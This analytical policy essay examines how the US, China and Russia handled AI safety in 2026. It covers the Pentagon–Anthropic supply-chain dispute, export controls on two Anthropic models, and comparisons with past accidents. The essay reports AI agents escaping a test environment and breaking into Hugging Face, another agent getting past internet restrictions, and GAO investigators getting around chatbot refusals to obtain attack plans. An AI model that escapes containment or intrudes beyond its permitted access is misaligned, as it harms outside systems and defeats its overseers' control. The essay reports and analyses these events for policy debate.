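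The Pentagon has kept stricter rules in at least one area, software development. Since September 2026, its programmers have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security. The code goes through the same or similar review and testing as code that people write, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An old standard is easier to apply here because the product is ordinary software that reviewers can read.

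The rules have a larger gap for AI systems that advise commanders. A program that recommends targets does not attack anything, so Directive 3000.09 may not cover it, even though a tired officer might approve its suggestions almost automatically. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Otherwise, the AI with the most influence over who gets attacked could go without the senior review.

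Khlaaf and West's argument holds up in part. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has formally exempted AI from its safety standard, and the military uses much of its AI to draft documents or summarise reports, tasks to which the standard has little relevance. But no official has published an equivalent threshold for AI models in combat, and the pressure for quick adoption in 2026 came from the defence secretary and the president as much as from companies. In that year's most prominent dispute, a company wanted the tighter limits.

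### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military under special terms for government users. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

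The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. So the two sides were arguing mainly about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

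Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect the government from suppliers that might sabotage or compromise its systems. They told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, District Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic, first provisionally in March and then in a final ruling in August. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them and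 had no "articulable basis" for believing it would sabotage its model.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged the Pentagon's notice under a procurement law. In April, with the United States at war with Iran, the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

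On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought the law applied to what it did, regardless of why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

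The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different laws. Lin judged the government's motives under one law. The appeals court applied another, under which it decided that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work its contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every contractor. Anthropic also says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026, *The D.C.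 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it likely to grant the request because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The Pentagon's basic concern is reasonable, since no army would want a supplier that could disable its equipment in the middle of a battle because it disapproved of the war. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. The designation went much further, and other companies will probably think carefully before insisting on their own limits.

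The restriction on autonomous warfare also had more practical importance than Parnell's statement suggested. In April the military revised its manual on choosing targets without announcing the change. The new edition foresees systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war might require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said a human was always involved in critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was describing current practice, so this doesn't contradict the manual's description of a possible future.

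Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position in this dispute a general rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that a military mission depends on, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. This protects troops from having a supplier cut off a system they rely on, but a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model the military is using may have to persuade officials to stop using it.

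### Caution that officials can waive

American officials saw several of the hazards early. They wrote the autonomous weapons directive when few such weapons existed, though the Patriot deaths had already occurred, and they began testing models for nuclear dangers before anyone was known to have used AI to build a bomb. They have been slower to recognise that a model may not do what its users intend, and made steerability a formal requirement only in June 2026.

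There is little evidence that American military and intelligence agencies gave up much or accepted much delay for safety. No weapon is publicly known to have been abandoned because of the senior review, and the 2024 prohibitions lasted less than two years. The clearest sacrifice of 2026 was for control, when the Pentagon gave up a model it had used in military operations rather than let the supplier keep two restrictions.

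Nobody outside the executive branch can stop the military from using an AI system solely because it is unsafe. All four officials who conduct the senior review work for the Pentagon. The courts reviewed how the government treated Anthropic but not whether Claude or its replacements were safe enough for war. Pathogen research has a stronger check. In 2019, CDC inspectors suspended work at the Army's own laboratory. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and covers the companies that build AI.

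The NNSA, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has used its knowledge of them to test AI. These tests meet the strictest standard for transfer because the same agency works on both technologies. Limits on acceptable risk have not carried over in the same way. American warheads have numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, but there is no comparable public figure for an AI system that helps choose targets.

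## Washington's response to the AI incidents of 2026

American officials have often tightened safety rules only after an accident. Congress intervened in the Army's open-air chemical weapons tests after thousands of sheep died, and the Atomic Energy Commission greatly enlarged its danger zone after fallout from the Bravo nuclear test burned islanders. In 2026, AI companies reported several accidents within a few months. None is known to have killed anyone, so they are an early test of whether warning shots change government policy.

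### Break-ins by AI agents

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for much of the industry. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to attack, and OpenAI did not notice for about a week. Outside investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. OpenAI called the episode "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world".

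More than one company had this problem. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

The table lists the administration's main measures that year.

| Date | Measure | Legally binding? | Who checks it | Cost to companies |
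|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Early government access to new models | No | The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify | Up to 30 days' delay for those that take part |
| 12 June | Limits on foreign access to two Anthropic models | Yes | Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew both models from all users |
| August | Talks on undisclosed safety measures | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
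| 29 September | White House accord | No | Auditors hired by the companies | Auditors' fees and staff time |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No, it coordinates and advises | The president and his chief of staff | None known |

The only measure known to be binding came a month before the Hugging Face attack.

### The June access order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invited developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using secret tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft gave the government 90 days with each model and that some industry officials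 wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway, under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an unnamed official said that the administration had earlier pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined.

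In a letter dated 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

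Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Anthropic still built a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

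In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

The order probably affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI said it had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. No law is known to have required this, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products after reportedly refusing a similar request. Companies may therefore feel pressure to comply with the administration's nominally voluntary requests.

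### Was it an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

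The second ground, foreign military intelligence, does not fit well with an order that applied equally to a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the government had a factual basis for this concern, given the models' reported abilities, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

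It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such use.

The government could reply that a rival can collect a huge number of a model's answers and train its own model on them, acquiring some of the original's abilities. This argument would probably fail, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, because export rules do not normally treat the mere possibility of copying as a transfer of technology. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and the legal question apparently remains open.

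The government's reason for concern was stronger than the procedure it followed. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who criticized the order as "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. Forecast International also points to "bad blood" between the company and the government after their dispute over military use of Claude, so it is hard to know whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way.

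### From secret talks to a voluntary accord

In July OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack, whereas the report behind the June order described only what someone might do with Fable 5. Yet no public record shows the government imposing a licence requirement on OpenAI in response. The defence reporter Patrick Tucker (2026) wrote in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August the White House was secretly discussing safety measures with AI companies. The companies offered ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts, while members of Congress criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

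Officials may have won valuable promises in these talks, and there are good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot check a promise they have not seen, and other developers cannot learn from it. This problem was more extreme in the Soviet germ programme, where secrecy kept institutes from learning about one another's accidents.

On 29 September, Trump signed a public accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (Fortune, 2026), the Associated Press described it as effectively a way for companies to police themselves.

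External auditors could still find problems that a company's own staff had missed or hidden. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and those audits are useful. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, and regulators can punish them and the executives who mislead them. The AI accord has no comparable penalties, and an auditor who found a model unsafe would have no legal power to stop its release. On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

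### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence since August, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other named leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four runs an agency whose main job is to prevent accidents with weapons or pathogens.

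The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how the government learns of AI break-ins and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* account of the Force's charter. That phrase suggests the Force may not ask Congress for new powers. In the 1969 review, officials gave Nixon a wider choice, which included ending the biological weapons programme.

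Clayton told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." This is plausible, since a rival with much better AI could gain a serious military advantage. But the first country to build a very powerful system would also be the first to face its failures, with no one else's accidents to learn from. The danger of losing the race also does not show that a month of testing would end the United States' lead. Like Clayton, the Pentagon counted delay as a danger in its January strategy.

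The Justice Department's task force focuses on people who misuse AI and, according to Engadget, will work with Clayton's. The June executive order likewise instructed prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers. These measures do not clearly address the kind of problem seen in July, when agents attacked Hugging Face without a criminal directing them.

### The argument over a light touch

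The administration argues that strict regulation would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. After the June order, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that it was unclear how officials would handle Chinese models that were equally dangerous but had fewer safeguards. A rule that applied only to American models would not solve that problem.

Administration officials can also point out that advanced AI helps defenders. The June order set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools to protect their systems. Holding back a model could leave those organisations exposed for longer. Defenders faced this problem in June, when the Commerce order temporarily took away Mythos 5, which was meant for them.

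In November two critics, the senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Clayton that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy". Their letter, reported in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), called for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports much stricter rules, adds that the Chinese government may be able to steal American companies' models. If he is right, being first would give the United States less of an advantage than Clayton assumes.

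Some of the companies want regulation too. Anthropic says the rules for testing and releasing models should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all called for a coordinated slowdown. Such calls are easy to make, and regulation might also hurt smaller competitors. But the companies' statements weaken the claim that the industry needs protection from every binding rule.

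The administration's budget also undermines its case. If it prefers stronger defences to regulation, it needs to fund them, but in the spring it proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The June order then gave the agency several new tasks.

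Political pressure increased in November, when technical failures halted air travel across the country and disrupted Microsoft's email and some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services. Some politicians suspected that AI was involved, but the homeland security secretary blamed ageing computers, and Microsoft and JPMorgan gave ordinary technical explanations. The only failure that officials publicly linked to AI was at the NSA, where an internal communications system went down while the agency was repairing a software flaw that researchers had found with AI's help. The failures are therefore poor evidence of AI attacks, though the NSA case shows that even fixing newly discovered flaws can cause disruption.

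Competition with China is a reasonable objection to long approval procedures, but a much weaker one to a law requiring companies to report serious accidents promptly, because such a law need not delay any model's release.

### The companies' own pauses

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it too had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models.

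In September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that gave them access to tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model because of safety concerns.

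The companies therefore interrupted development itself, which no known government measure did. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two finished models, but Anthropic could keep training their successors. The companies could also act on test results that officials might not see for weeks, if at all.

But the companies decided when their pauses began and ended, and outsiders had few ways to verify them. A company that stops alone also loses ground to competitors that continue, which helps explain why executives want a coordinated slowdown. The government could solve that problem by making every developer stop under the same conditions, but as of early December it had not tried.

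### The auditors test four chatbots

On 18 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the results of a covert test of the chatbots Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. All four initially refused to help plan an attack. GAO's investigators got around the refusals and obtained what they judged to be a viable plan from each in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people and two were for attacks on the electrical grid, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

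The test shows that the companies' safeguards were unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of how likely an attack is, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out the plan. The investigators also used versions of the chatbots that were available in the spring, and companies have released newer ones since. GAO did not say which chatbot had produced which plan, so neither customers nor Congress can use the report to compare the companies.

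Even so, GAO's result makes the government's June decision look inconsistent. Commerce had restricted Fable 5 after researchers got past its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. No similar order is known to have followed GAO's finding that people could get past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtain attack plans, including two for bombings meant to kill many people.

### Prospects in the new Congress

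Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the GAO test, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. She has promised an early hearing and may propose compulsory testing before companies release new models.

Her party gained a large majority in the November elections. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that they had won at least 252 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Wiblin thinks this is possible, citing polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if these slow development.

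Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 38 Republican representatives. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and wrote in early November that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

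Wiblin suggests several ways to make progress despite the veto:

- Congress could pass narrow measures that both parties like, such as better security against the theft of models. Protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents might also attract enough votes.
- It could attach money for AI testing to a defence or spending bill that the president would find hard to reject.
- Senators could block nominees for important AI posts.
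- Committees could make company staff answer questions under oath about accidents and unpublished safety tests.

Hearings are the easiest of these because they don't need the president's signature. They could reveal what the administration and the companies agreed in August, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. Wiblin expects overriding a veto of stronger rules would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks companies might fully automate AI research as early as 2027, so a law passed only after such an incident could come too late.

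According to Wiblin, nothing did more to build support in Congress than the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. The incidents may therefore have changed legislators' views more than they changed the administration's conduct. They probably also influenced the September accord, which followed weeks of public alarm, though the executives' call for a slowdown is another likely cause.

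### Restrictions on misuse, requests about control

The government recognized the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks before any disaster. In June it planned secret tests of models' ability to carry out such attacks, and it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before anyone was known to have used them for a serious one. Its public measures dealt much less with agents that might act without human direction, although OpenAI and Anthropic now had evidence of that danger from their own tests.

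The June access order was a preemptive precaution that caused substantial losses, but these fell on Anthropic and its customers. The government gave up little money or capability of its own. After the July attack, companies' known losses came mainly from voluntary pauses.

In June Commerce, acting from outside the industry, made a company withdraw a finished model. In that respect the AI companies faced a stronger check than Detrick's managers or the designers of Castle Bravo did. But Commerce answers to the president, acted in secret and relied on doubtful legal authority. The auditors under the September accord will depend less on the president, though they can't stop a release.

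The order also has a clear precedent in controls on weapons of mass destruction. Export law lets officials tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might support such weapons, as Just Security explains, and Commerce used the same type of letter against Anthropic. The government reused a method for keeping dangerous technology away from foreigners. There is much less sign that it applied the habits that made laboratories and warheads safer, such as investigating every accident or requiring developers to fix a known fault before work continues.

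## Accident records and AI policy in China and Russia

American companies disclosed the best-known AI break-ins of 2026, but some analysts expect the worst AI accident to happen in China. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued this in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They tried to predict how a government would handle AI from how it had handled earlier disasters.

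### The argument from China's record

Drexel and Kelley explained their reasoning in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which Joe Webster published in his newsletter, the China-Russia Report. It has four steps:

1. AI can cause serious harm without anyone misusing it, for example if a weapon mistakes a school for a bunker or people rely too soon on AI in the financial system.
2. China has a loose safety culture, in which the promise of a new technology nearly always outweighs its risks.
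3. When something goes wrong, the state hides it and punishes people who speak up.
4. The public therefore never learns to distrust the technology, and the next project starts with the same habits.

The third step matters most. Kelley accepts that optimism about AI is not dangerous by itself, but she worries about a state that protects it by suppressing bad news. She thinks the United States was once just as hopeful about technology but became warier through hard experience.

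The evidence for Chinese optimism about AI is thin. Drexel and Kelley cite a survey in which about four in five Chinese respondents were hopeful about AI, against 35 percent of Americans. These figures match a 2022 Ipsos poll, which asked whether products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos cautioned that its Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People who like AI products may also still want the military to test its software.

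### Chernobyl as a precedent

Drexel and Kelley open their essay with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which they blame on a failure of simple safety measures, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". The worst nuclear accident happened at this power station, although most people during the Cold War worried about the arms race.

The reactor's history supports them. The nuclear reaction sped up as the cooling water turned to steam. Inserting the control rods, which had graphite sections, could also briefly increase the reaction at the bottom of the core. On 26 April, during a badly run safety test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods probably helped cause the surge that destroyed the reactor. Designers knew of this effect from tests at another station in 1983 but had not corrected it, and the operators apparently did not understand the danger. The government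 evacuated the nearest town about 36 hours after the explosion and told the world a day later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

But democracies also have such accidents. A commission of Japan's parliament called the 2011 Fukushima disaster "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company that ran the plant. The commission published its findings within 16 months of the accident, whereas the Soviet government at first blamed Chernobyl mostly on the plant's operators.

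China's record also varies by industry. The country runs more than 50 nuclear power reactors and has had no known accident at them that seriously harmed the public. Its airlines had no fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022. International standards probably helped in both industries, and a plane crash is hard to hide. Yet after the March 2022 crash, which killed 132 people, investigators did not publish a full explanation, and in 2025 the regulator cited national security in refusing a request for more information. Chinese organisations can therefore be careful even when the state is secretive, but AI developers have no comparable set of tested safety practices to copy.

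### A gene editor and the whistleblowers

Drexel mentions He Jiankui, a scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. The case shows that a reckless scientist could get past weak supervision, but it is a poor example of a state ignoring a disaster, because China punished him and changed its law. A court found that He had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime.

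Kelley's examples concern people who raised the alarm. In the 1990s, blood dealers in Henan and other provinces mixed donors' blood, removed the plasma and injected the remaining cells back into the donors. This infected at least tens of thousands of people with HIV, and officials harassed doctors who publicised it. Britain also concealed a scandal in which infected blood gave more than 30,000 people HIV or hepatitis C, and a public inquiry set out the full story only in 2024.

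During the 2003 SARS epidemic, the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than officials admitted. Within two weeks the Communist Party had removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. The government then built an electronic system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to national authorities. But when a new disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials told doctors to clear reports with them first. In early January 2020, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about the disease.

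The Chinese government learned after 2003 that it needed faster reports, but local officials still had reasons to delay them. Kelley's claim in the interview that whistleblowers have essentially no protection therefore fits the evidence better than the idea that China learns nothing from disasters.

### SARS in Beijing and brucellosis in Lanzhou

Laboratory accidents are closer to the kind of failure an AI project might have. In late 2003, after the SARS epidemic had ended, laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan caught the virus in separate accidents. The following spring, the virus escaped from the national virology institute in Beijing, part of China's Center for Disease Control.

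A graduate student at the institute fell ill on 25 March 2004, and a researcher there fell ill about three weeks later. The student had travelled home to Anhui province, where her mother, a doctor, looked after her, caught SARS and died. A nurse who treated the student in Beijing also fell ill and infected five people, so there were nine cases in all.

Neither of the two laboratory workers was known to have handled live SARS virus. Investigators concluded that staff had moved virus from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one because they wrongly believed they had killed it. Officials did not announce the first suspected case until four weeks after the student fell ill. But they then closed the institute, monitored hundreds of contacts and contained the outbreak within weeks. The head of the Center for Disease Control resigned, and in November the government issued national safety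 rules for pathogen laboratories.

The second accident happened at a state-owned factory in Lanzhou that made a livestock vaccine against brucellosis, a disease that can cause long-lasting fever and joint pain but rarely spreads between people. Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, staff used expired disinfectant to treat the factory's exhaust gas. Live bacteria escaped, and the wind carried them to a nearby veterinary research institute.

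Students at the institute began testing positive in November. In December, the factory stopped making the vaccine and the authorities publicly named it as the source. The government cancelled the factory's licence for the vaccine in January 2020. But officials did not release a count for the wider population until September 2020, when they reported 3,245 people with antibodies to the bacteria. By the end of November they had confirmed more than 10,000, and they reported no deaths.

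Residents waited more than a year to learn how far the bacteria had spread. The pandemic explains some of that delay, and city officials were far more open than the Soviet army was after the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. Even so, the delay is the strongest evidence from these accidents for Drexel and Kelley's argument.

The two accidents are weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories are unusually careless. In both, people trusted a treatment that had not killed the germs, and American staff at Dugway made the same mistake with anthrax for about a decade. China is not known to publish a national accident rate that could be compared with the American figures.

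### COVID-19

Scientists have not established how COVID-19 began. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group said most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and several have low confidence in their conclusions. COVID-19 therefore cannot count as a known laboratory accident. Drexel cites it as an example of crisis mismanagement, and officials in Wuhan could have mismanaged the outbreak wherever the virus came from.

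### The biosecurity law of 2020

China was drafting a biosecurity law before the pandemic. The legislature passed it in October 2020, and it took effect the following April. The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must register it or obtain approval. The law also forbids concealing or delaying a required report of an outbreak, or stopping someone else from making one.

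On paper, the law directly addresses the failure in Wuhan. But government bodies control what the public hears about major incidents, and the law also bans spreading "false" biosecurity information. Police had accused Li Wenliang of making false statements, and a doctor who knows this may still hesitate to speak before officials confirm the danger.

The law leaves the armed forces to write their own rules in line with its principles. Outsiders can therefore read China's requirements for civilian laboratories, but not necessarily those for military ones.

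### Rules for civilian AI

Chinese regulators have the power to hold back an AI model, and they have used it. Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on training data and content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and be registered with the authorities. The search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, after regulators approved it.

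The main concern behind the rules was political speech. They also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a similar accident at a Chinese company could begin outside these particular rules.

Government-backed guidance does cover more extreme dangers. A national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework warns that models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons and that humans could lose control of AI, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

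China has also created a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). It is a network of existing universities and research bodies centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist.

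In 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad, and Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test Chinese models itself. Three of its members run safety tests, some of which examine whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Outsiders cannot always tell how good these tests are. The association's exact relationship to the government is also unclear. Its experts seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but the government may have backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions.

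Kelley raised the same doubt in 2023, asking whether China's support for AI standards was "all for show". Chinese leaders have since repeated their warnings. In November 2026, Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the government also wants AI to spread through the economy as quickly as possible.

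China's support for open models creates a particular difficulty because a company cannot shut off every copy of a model once people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could shut off Fable 5. At a conference in July 2026, Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, according to Quartz (2026), although officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Such limits could reduce misuse abroad, but officials might want them mainly to protect China's technology.

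### The People's Liberation Army

Much less is known about safety rules in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires senior review and the retesting of modified weapons. The PLA may have secret rules, but outsiders cannot judge how strict they are or whether commanders can waive them.

Chinese diplomats have supported human control of military AI since at least 2021, but they define unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. In a paper submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, China included among the basic characteristics of such a weapon that nobody can stop it once it has started. A weapon with an off switch could therefore fall outside the definition, even if its operators understood little of what it was doing.

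Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed Chinese defence journals in 2024 and found that some specialists worried AI systems would be unreliable or easy for an enemy to deceive. It is unclear whether commanders act on these warnings. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army could make its leaders cautious about autonomous weapons, but it could also make machines attractive to leaders who distrust their officers.

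We can learn little about the PLA from the civilian safety network. Singer and colleagues report that one member of the China AI Safety and Development Association also offers testing services to the arms industry. However, there is no public sign that the association's safety work applies to the PLA.

### Russia's military AI

Russia has made general promises in public but has said little about how its armed forces carry them out. The defence ministry announced a department for AI in 2022. The following year, Russia told the United Nations talks in a document that people must keep control of weapons that use AI and remain responsible for them. Yet Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 it was one of only three countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on them.

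Russian forces are also using more autonomy in the war against Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate, but it based its description partly on captured drones. No public document shows how Russia tested the drone, how often it attacks the wrong target, or whether anyone outside the chain of command could withdraw it. Russia may have safeguards that it hasn't disclosed, or it may have none.

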